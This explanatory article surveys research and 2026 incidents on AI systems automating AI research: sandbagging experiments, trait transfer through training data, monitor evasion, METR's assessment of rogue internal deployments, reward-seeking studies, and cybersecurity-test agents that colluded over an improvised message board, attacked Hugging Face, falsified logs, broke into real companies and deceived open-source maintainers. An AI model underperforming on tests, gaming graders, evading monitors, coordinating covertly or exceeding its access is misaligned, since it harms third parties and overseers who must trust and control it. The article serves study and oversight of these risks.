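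By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed the above-trend score of its latest model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and investment. In an interview the following month, reported by The News International, senior leader Koray Kavukcuoglu said that recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI helping to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

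The two statements are hard to reconcile if they describe the same gains over the same period. They could both be true if improvements are getting harder to find, as in the second row of the table of growth rates, where the system puts in more effort every month but its score still rises in a straight line. In that case, AI could be doing much of the work at Google DeepMind without progress accelerating. The public figures don't show whether this happened.

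### More room and more records

Openly automated research gives a misaligned system more opportunities, because the system writes code that few people read closely, runs experiments whose results people take on trust, and prepares data for the next model. The essay *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that AI systems could sabotage alignment experiments or poison the training of future systems. According to the technology site The Decoder, Anthropic warns that rare misalignment could also compound accidentally as models build their successors.

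Human review limits these opportunities, but it now also slows the companies down. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* calls this an example of Amdahl's law, the rule that when one part of a process speeds up, the slowest remaining part limits the overall speed. If review takes a fifth of a project's time and everything else becomes instant, the project can go only five times as fast. To go faster than that, a company has to review less or let AI do the reviewing.

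But automated research also leaves better records than human research does. A person can have an idea without recording it, while an AI agent has to call a tool, change a file or start a job on a company's machines, and the company can log each of these actions. It can also save the model's written reasoning, compare versions of the code and repeat suspicious experiments. A system that tried to influence its successor would have to leave traces somewhere in these records, although nobody may look at them in time.

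Outsiders could measure how closely anyone is watching for gains in AI capability. The paper version of *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking how researchers spend their time, how much of a research budget goes to computing instead of people, and how often AI systems subvert the work. Anthropic's own measurements include how well it can oversee and interrupt its agents. Publishing such measurements remains mostly voluntary. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the public evidence as patchy and warns that an "intelligence explosion" may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

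Developers and outsiders may also disagree about what the evidence shows, even when no system is hiding anything. Anthropic judged in its August 2026 risk report that catastrophic risks from automated research were low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed, but found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

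### Can a model hide an ability in a test?

Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability in a test. In December 2024, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, showed that models would do this when given a reason. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Meinke, Schoen, Scheurer and colleagues gave models multiplication problems and let them find a document stating that their arithmetic skills would be removed if they scored above 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99% right when a high score was in its interest and 34% when it was not. The score of OpenAI's o1 fell from 82% to 62%.

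OpenAI and Apollo studied similar behaviour in 2025, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. In one trial, OpenAI's o3 read that it would not be deployed if it did too well in chemistry, and it deliberately gave wrong answers. The researchers then trained models to reason about rules against covert behaviour, and o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across a wide range of tests. Part of the improvement may have come from the models' growing awareness that they were being tested, which the researchers found reduced covert actions by itself.

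These results concern models' tendency to sandbag under conditions that researchers designed to encourage it. Two other experiments from 2025 tested how well people could detect sandbagging if it happened. In *LLMs Can Covertly Sandbag on Capability Evaluations Against Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, Li, Phuong and Siegel told models to underperform on tests of dangerous abilities while another model read their reasoning. When the models did underperform, the monitor missed it 16% to 36% of the time. A developer who ran many tests would therefore have had a good chance of catching such a model at least once, provided its failures to hide were not all on the same tests.

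*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, describes a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models and trained some of them to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, under certain conditions. The other team tried to identify those models by questioning all five, examining their internal activity and training them further, but could not do so reliably. Further training was the most effective method. A single correct demonstration of the task was enough to bring out the sandbagging models' full ability, but the same training sometimes improved the other models too, so a higher score afterward did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

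That last problem matters less to a developer who only needs to know how capable a model is, because training the model to do its best reveals the ability, whatever the reason for the earlier low score. But the method needs someone who can supply a correct answer, which becomes harder on tasks that no person can do. By October 2026, ordinary safety reports covered the question. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

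### Can a trait pass to the next model unseen?

Companies often train new models partly on text that older models wrote. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested whether such text can pass on a trait that nobody can see in it. They told a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that was not a plain list of numbers and trained a second copy of the original model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

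They repeated the experiment with a new teacher, a version of the larger GPT-4.1 that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. They also removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students that learned from an ordinary teacher's numbers.

The effect appeared when teacher and student came from the same original model, or from models with the same starting weights, and mostly disappeared otherwise. Cloud and colleagues proved a mathematical result that helps explain this. Suppose two models begin with identical weights, and training has moved the teacher's weights slightly in some direction. If the student then takes one small enough training step towards imitating the teacher's output, on any material, its weights cannot move in the opposite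 direction to the teacher's. They will usually move at least slightly in the same direction, and the student picks up some of what the teacher had learned.

Ability can pass between models in the same way. In another experiment by the same researchers, a small image-recognition network correctly identified more than half of a set of handwritten digits, although it had never trained on digits. It had trained only on a teacher network's outputs for images of random noise, and these were not the outputs the teacher used to name digits.

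Inspecting training data may therefore not be enough to keep an older model's traits out of a newer one. The experiments do not show a model deliberately passing on a goal, since researchers chose both the trait, such as a love of owls, and the training data. A company could reduce the risk by using a teacher from a different model family than the student, or by training its next model from scratch. The risk is harder to avoid if a company repeatedly updates the same base model with data from earlier versions, because each version then has the shared starting point that the effect requires.

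### A training run that made shortcuts harder to see

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a related problem in Google's own training. During one run, Google penalised a model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, so the training would have seemed to be working to anyone reading the reasoning. But over the same run, the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

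This could have happened without the model planning to deceive anyone. If training penalises a model for writing about shortcuts, it will learn to write about them less, whether or not it takes fewer. Dragan and Popa gave the case as a reason for Google's policy of not penalising what its models write in their reasoning. The developers lost part of the record they would use to notice if the model secretly became more capable, although it did not do so in this case. They discovered this loss because they had a way to count shortcuts that didn't rely on the model's own account.

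### Is the computing power too hard to hide?

The main objection to hidden self-improvement is that serious training needs a great deal of computing power, which is expensive and in constant demand. If a company trained its best model on 100,000 chips for 90 days, a system that secretly diverted 1% of those chips would need about 25 years to repeat the run. With half of them, it could finish in six months, but everyone else at the company would notice that their jobs had slowed down. This is a strong objection to the idea that a model could secretly train a much more capable successor from scratch.

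Smaller improvements need far less compute. Davidson, Denain, Villalobos and Bas (2023), in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, studied techniques that developers apply after the main training run, such as further training on a narrow set of tasks or giving a model tools. Most of the techniques improved results on a relevant benchmark by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and the extra training typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original run. In the imaginary company, 1% of the original run is 90,000 chip-days, so the diverted 1,000 chips could do the work in 90 days, or a run a tenth of that size in nine days.

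This reply is limited because the gains apply to particular kinds of task, and a good company will already have made many of them openly, leaving fewer for a secret project to find. The system would also need access to the weights and a way to use the altered model. Whether agents inside AI companies would take such steps without permission depends on their tendencies, which cannot be inferred from the amount of computing required.

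The measures companies use to track progress could also miss such gains. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree limits on new models based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first phase of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures. He pointed out, however, that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later phase in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A limit based on loss alone would therefore miss improvements from that phase, even if developers made them deliberately. Kaplan also argued that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight because alignment is so uncertain.

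Records of how a company uses its chips would be better evidence of unauthorised training. The allocation of computing power is one of the measurements Anthropic wants to make public. But partway through METR's assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. An outsider looking for secret training runs would want much the same records, although finding such runs was not the purpose of the check.

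Small hidden gains could add up to a large gap between what an AI system can do and what its developers think it can do. Suppose a company believes that its system is improving by 10% a month when the true figure is 11%. After three years, the system would be about 39% more capable than the company thought. But the company would test the system many times along the way, and each accurate test would correct the estimate. To keep its lead hidden, the system would have to deliberately underperform every time, including on tests it had not seen before and through rounds of training meant to bring out its best performance.

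## Would AI agents act on their own inside the companies that build them?

In the staged scenario, an AI system with a hidden ability would start a rogue deployment before it escaped. This means it would run unauthorised agents on its developer's computers, the nearest ones it could use. Suppose an engineer leaves an agent to run experiments overnight. The agent starts several more agents under the engineer's account, and they keep working on something else after the experiments have finished.

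In this example, the model's weights stay where they were, and the company can switch off every machine involved once somebody notices. Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its own models, which METR reviewed, listed nine routes to a later catastrophe. They included "persistent rogue internal deployment" and, separately, "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation."

Tests that developers run just before a release can come too late to catch a rogue deployment, because staff may already have been using the model for months. Some models are never released to the public. In August 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that its staff were heavily using an unreleased model for coding, agentic work and generating data.

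### What four companies showed METR

The fullest public evidence on rogue deployments is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. They also supplied unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each on what METR could disclose, and then wrote the public report.

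METR assessed whole companies instead of single models, because the danger also depends on agents' permissions and who monitors them. It sorted its findings into means (the harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards).

### Good engineers, poor strategists

To assess whether agents had the means to act on their own, METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' own accounts of how they used agents. Agents completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, as in rebuilding an existing program or making code run faster. They did much worse when a task called for strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an opponent.

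80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a podcast episode about the findings, gives examples of poor judgement. Someone gave Claude Opus 4.7 four days of internet access and $5,000, and told it to make as much money as possible. In four runs it made nothing. In a separate experiment by Andon Labs, an AI system running a shop in San Francisco ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. Its scheduling mistakes closed the shop for three days.

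According to METR, agents do best when they can make many small attempts and get quick feedback on each. A secret plan allows few such attempts, since the first failure may expose it.

In the most direct test, METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misaligned Claude. He wrote 32 strategies for getting around the company's monitoring, half of them effective and half not. Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling which were effective, getting about 16 of the 32 right. They would presumably have found it even harder to invent a good strategy.

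### Why an agent might take more than its share

To assess motive, METR relied mainly on what agents had already done. It had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The incidents came from companies' published safety reports, private disclosures and METR's own tests. METR rated each by how far the agent had knowingly overstepped its instructions and how much it had done to avoid detection. It gave little weight to demonstrations that researchers had staged to provoke bad behaviour.

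Many of the incidents were reward hacking, which means cheating to score well on a task instead of doing what was intended. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. According to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a newsletter article about the report, the agent had cheated in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on long tasks. Companies usually report much lower rates, because cheating becomes this common only when tasks are very hard or impossible. Newer models are not reliably more honest. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about finishing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for its predecessor.

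One case shows how cheating could lead to a rogue deployment. Opus 4.6 was told to solve a problem using an older model, GPT-3.5, through an account it had been given, but the account had run out of credit. Opus reasoned that the scorer would check only the answers, so it searched the internet for a free model and used it instead. Agents often work under limits on computing power, and an agent that has learned to finish its task by any means has a reason to look for more computing power.

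METR concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions, sometimes egregiously, to complete the work or appear to. But outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. This is evidence against current agents already pursuing a takeover, though it is weaker evidence about a system that would wait before acting.

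### What would stop them

The agents' opportunity to act on their own depended largely on whether monitoring worked. The most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, and their design prevented them from carrying out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. The companies said they had not deliberately trained this reasoning to look legible. METR therefore thought that reading it was likely to reveal harmful plans. The companies' monitoring systems had caught many real instances of harmful behaviour, but the systems varied in quality.

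Rein found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring, which the company fixed as it learned of them. Unlike a model, he could take notes and brainstorm without being monitored. METR judged that the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had covered that work.

He also estimated that a misaligned Claude would get caught within a few days, or weeks at most, because achieving anything would take so many actions. If each unauthorised action had a 2% chance of being noticed, the chance of going unnoticed would be about 36% after 50 actions and less than 2% after 200. This assumes that the chances are independent, but monitoring with a blind spot may miss the same kind of action every time.

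Most companies use their own models to monitor their agents, so a misaligned model might be asked to report on itself. A company can test the monitor by showing it invented examples of misconduct and seeing whether it flags them. According to 80,000 Hours, companies were not yet doing this on a large scale, because most did not think their models were colluding.

### Small deployments that a company could still stop

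METR concluded that internal agents at all four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. An agent could take roughly as much computing power as the employee it worked for could use, set up other agents on it and hide them from casual oversight. An agent that found a gap in Anthropic's monitoring might have been able to run about one copy of an existing frontier model.

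Agents could not have hidden a much larger deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a priority. To survive an investigation, an agent would need to keep its transcripts, billing records and network logs consistent with one another, and one mistake could expose it. Getting its weights out of the company would have been harder still, because Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve any access to model weights.

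These limits may already be out of date, because the models METR studied dated from the start of the year and it expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

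### How far the companies controlled the result

The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR considered this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But they could withdraw silently until they approved the release of their information, so a company that disliked what METR was finding could have left without the public knowing it had taken part.

The companies could also redact or anonymise unpublished information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admits this judgement was subjective. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor changes in response to their comments.

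METR also acknowledged that it needed to stay on good terms with the companies. It challenged redactions only when it had a relatively strong reason to, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, but the report is a poor guide to which company was safest.

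METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, but no second report covering several companies seems to have appeared by early December. In October, one of the companies, Anthropic, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and that the team would publish its own risk assessments.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older, much weaker terms. They had only Anthropic's internal report to work from, and the company could have vetoed publication. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

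Even a thorough assessment of a single month soon goes out of date. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the governance research group GovAI, recommends continuous assessment from inside the companies, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The assessment would cover how companies monitor their agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned.

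### Cheating, seeking reward and wanting power

Agents could have very different motives for a rogue deployment. One that took extra computing power to finish a task would have no further use for the machines once it had its score, while one that wanted lasting control of resources for some purpose of its own would want to keep them.

Reward-seeking, in which a model works out what will earn a high reward and acts to get it, lies between these. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, uses four examples to explain how it differs from reward hacking.

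| | Does what the designers intended | Gets reward in a way they did not intend |
|---|---|---|
| Does not reason about reward | Solves a coding task as intended | A simple program steers a boat in circles to collect points |
| Reasons about reward | Considers faking a test result but expects the grader to notice | Fakes the result because it expects to get away with it |

A model that behaves well only because it expects a grader to notice may stop behaving well when it expects no one to check. That makes it dangerous even if gaining power is not one of its goals. Platformer reported that most of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were looking for information about the program that scored their work.

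In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) argues that ordinary training could produce such an attack. An agent earns reward for completing a mission and loses some if an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose success is worth 10 points, and the agent succeeds 20% of the time if it follows the rule and 90% if it breaks it. Following the rule earns 2 points on average. If the monitor catches one violation in ten and the penalty is 30 points, breaking the rule earns an average of 9 − 3 = 6 points. The monitor would have to catch more than 23% of violations for following the rule to earn more.

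Training this way teaches the agent to treat safety rules as obstacles. It may also make the agent better at avoiding the monitor, in which case more training makes the agent less safe. Baum adds that separate alignment training may not solve the problem, because an agent that can tell the two kinds of training apart may learn to obey the rules only during alignment training.

### What training seems to produce

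Experiments now offer some evidence on this. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores its attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model that aims for high scores and one that aims to do the job properly will behave identically as long as the grader rewards good work. Researchers can only tell them apart by making the two aims conflict.

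Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. These taught one copy that the grader rewarded finishing tasks by any means while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and taught the other the reverse. The researchers used documents because a model might suspect a test if they told it directly what the grader rewarded.

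In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, and then could not finish its task without the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing | Believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

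The late version was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. Its behaviour changed because it came to believe that the grader rewarded honesty, so its good conduct in that condition is weak evidence of what it would do with no grader present.

The same pattern appeared across 14 coding tests. Later versions increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences, even on matters as trivial as which quotation marks to use, when users or developers wanted the opposite. Their preferences between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the training had not simply made them more obedient. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a summary on OpenAI's alignment blog, describes a similar result in a test where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports.

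Learning to cheat also seems to strengthen reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues applied their method to a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to reward-hack. The gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

It is not yet clear how general the effect is. In December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One failed replication on a different model does not overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning does not always make a model a reward-seeker.

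Differences in training might explain why. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during training. It predicts that, for the same total computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

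In a simplified example, 100,000 practice attempts cover 10 kinds of task, so a trick that works on only one kind gets about 10,000 chances to earn reward. If the attempts cover 1,000 kinds, the trick gets about 100 chances. A habit of asking what the grader will score highly can earn reward in all 100,000 attempts either way. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, similarly found that reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it starts out very rare, as long as training is varied enough.

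This evidence neither shows that training produces a lasting wish for power nor rules it out. A model might please its grader because it values approval, or because approval protects some other goal from being trained away. Højmark and colleagues' method does not distinguish between these motives. Only the second fits the argument from instrumental goals, in which a system cooperates until it no longer has to.

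A model's motives could also fall somewhere in between. A classic reward-seeker cares only about its reward for the current task, but Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that nearby motivations are at least as plausible and carry different risks. For example, a model that cared about being chosen for future use would have a reason to plan beyond the task. Outside investigators could learn more about such motives if they could run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data. METR asked for this access after the July attack.

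### What employees fear about unreleased models

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios in November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates described models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests.

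The sources gave two main reasons. The first was that reinforcement learning was making models better at gaming their rewards, including by getting past safeguards. The second was that the most advanced models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If that is common, it weakens one of METR's main grounds for reassurance in the spring, that written reasoning would probably reveal a harmful plan.

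Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Employees also debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic said that its responsibility began in training, that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed early training of a recent model to improve security.

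The article's sources were anonymous, and it gives no failure rates or test conditions to compare with METR's results. It is good evidence that many informed people are worried, but much weaker evidence of what the models would do. Anthropic's point about internal use does not depend on the article. Keeping a model from the public prevents customers from misusing it, but leaves it running on the machines where a rogue deployment would begin.

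## What happened when AI agents left their test environments in 2026?

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged that AI agents had broken into other organisations' real computer systems during tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that agents in one of its tests had tried to deceive real people. Most of these agents were taking cybersecurity tests, in which a model attacks practice targets so that testers can measure how dangerous it could be. Testers often switch off some of a model's safeguards to see its full ability.

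These are the closest real events so far to the covert spread described in takeover scenarios. How close they are depends on whether the agents copied their weights, whether any kept running undetected afterwards, and whether they pursued any goal beyond completing the task.

### Messages between OpenAI's agents

In a technical report published in late August, OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to 8 May. During a training run that day, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on the internet, which it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent spent a long time looking for a workaround and tried to get online through an internal service that supplied agents with software. It failed, but happened to leave a file on the service.

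On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing protein database reasoned that agents elsewhere might have it. It left a note on the same service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From the next day, other agents found such notes and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board. OpenAI had given the agents access to the service for installing software, so they could use the board without breaking into anything. By 26 May, some had reached the internet, partly by using information from the board. At about that time, an internal team noticed an agent using the board and going online, but the agents kept exchanging messages.

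On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the service. They were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models find and exploit security flaws. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced the activity to the benchmark and the improvised message board. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test.

The agents used the service so heavily that it went down late on 4 July. Another alert followed on 5 July, and this time staff found the break-in, took the service offline and revoked the agents' access. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet understand the significance of the messages. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

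### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July, agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board. Most of them ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board and internet access were available. This part of the incident comes closest to hidden self-improvement, because the model may have learned to seek out other agents through practice its developers did not know about. But OpenAI had also deliberately trained the model to be persistent and to work with other agents, so the accidental practice may have added little.

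The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold material related to their tasks. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own commands on 41 of its production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and read some private data. In less than 13 hours, they went from running commands on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. Many of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside their control shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

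Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the incident had affected its data. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI's staff to unusual activity in their own research systems, where agents had again gained extensive control. The following day, the two companies compared evidence and realised they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July.

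OpenAI's staff stopped the benchmark and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. By 23 July, they had reported shutting down all work with that family of models and locked away the weights. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and inference for the main model and others derived from it. Staff then found one more version from the same family still in light use and shut it down on 29 July.

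Nine days after the first commands ran on Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI discovered that its agents were probably responsible. An alert about OpenAI's own machines led to the discovery, so the company might have taken longer if the agents had left those machines alone.

### What the independent investigators found

Two METR researchers and Redwood Research's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly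 available model running with fewer safeguards than usual.

The trouble usually began with impossible tasks. An estimated 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's targets can't be solved using the flaw agents must exploit. Agents with such tasks found one another while looking for ways to cheat. According to Greenblatt (2026) in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they had a cheat that worked on every task within four hours.

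The agents did not simply submit the answers they already had, because they believed that an automated scorer would read the records of their work and disqualify any agent that had cheated. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so they could have got full marks by submitting those answers. Instead, they spent days trying to fool the check they expected, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

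The extent of the agents' cooperation was new. One agent with a large computing budget handed out hundreds of assignments, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that could be traced to it. Agents agreed on ways to reserve shared equipment and veto one another's plans, though one allowed only about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own scores but teach the others something. One agent gave in to pressure from its peers and concluded "Sacrifice rational," even though it still had much of its budget left.

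This bears on the old question of whether many copies of a model would act together in a takeover. Nobody had told these agents to form a group, yet more than 90% of those active on the board during the attack joined in. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents realised the attack was unethical and outside their task. The agents joined because they thought the cheating research would be widely useful and because they were inclined to help their peers. OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in some settings, which might partly explain this.

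At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions, and about 7% falsified small parts of those records. In every case the investigators saw, the agents who discussed tampering wanted to fool the scorer, not people. They seemed uninterested in altering their written reasoning, where they stated their intentions openly. This is somewhat reassuring about their motives, but a record falsified to fool a scorer could also mislead a human investigator.

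The investigation had important limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could redact unpublished information, though the investigators noted where redactions removed anything important to their conclusions. They could not run the research model themselves. There were far too many records to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, even though agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They did not notice Sol lying but could not rule it out. They also did not examine how training had produced the agents' behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

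### Anthropic's three break-ins

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, found all three incidents by the next day and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed the break-ins.

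An outside company, Irregular, had provided the test environment. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. Three versions of Claude responded differently when they came across real systems.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It obtained login details and access to several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised that the system was real, but this did not make it stop. In two, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

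Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used what it collected there to get further into the company's systems. Early on, Claude had reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real. It then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. It also tried several ways to get money for a phone number it needed, but none worked.

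An unreleased research version scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Later in the run, it identified the company as real and unrelated to the exercise, and stopped. Anthropic cautiously suggests that newer models may behave better, but three incidents involving different tasks are not enough to establish a trend.

### An attempt to deceive real people

According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute had deliberately given its agents internet access, so unlike the agents in the other cases, they did not escape. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. To compare two simulated networks, it ran seven models on them a total of 122 times. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, targeting real people and organisations.

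Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). These percentages are a poor guide to how often such behaviour would happen elsewhere, because one agent took most of the actions during one long effort and left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, apparently because it wrongly thought the project was connected to its task. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press for approval. It also sent messages and files to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. When someone publicly challenged the proposed change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

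A human maintainer refused the code. According to the technical report quoted by the software developer Willison (2026) in *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*, a member of the public who suspected that the code was malicious opened it in an isolated environment, to which the agent briefly had access. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that several attempts had failed only narrowly, because people were vigilant.

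AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. But the activity had started on 25 July. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had nothing designed to watch the test as it ran.

Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically instructed to. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to think that the challenge had no legitimate solution. In others, it overstepped even though it had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended. AISI could not establish when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it thought they were part of a fictional scenario.

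### Meta, Google and Moonshot

Meta disclosed its case on 5 August. In a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said that a mistake by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access during a test, and that the model had exploited a weakness in another company's service. The Information reported that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it had altered the other company's internal systems. Irregular said this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had already disclosed.

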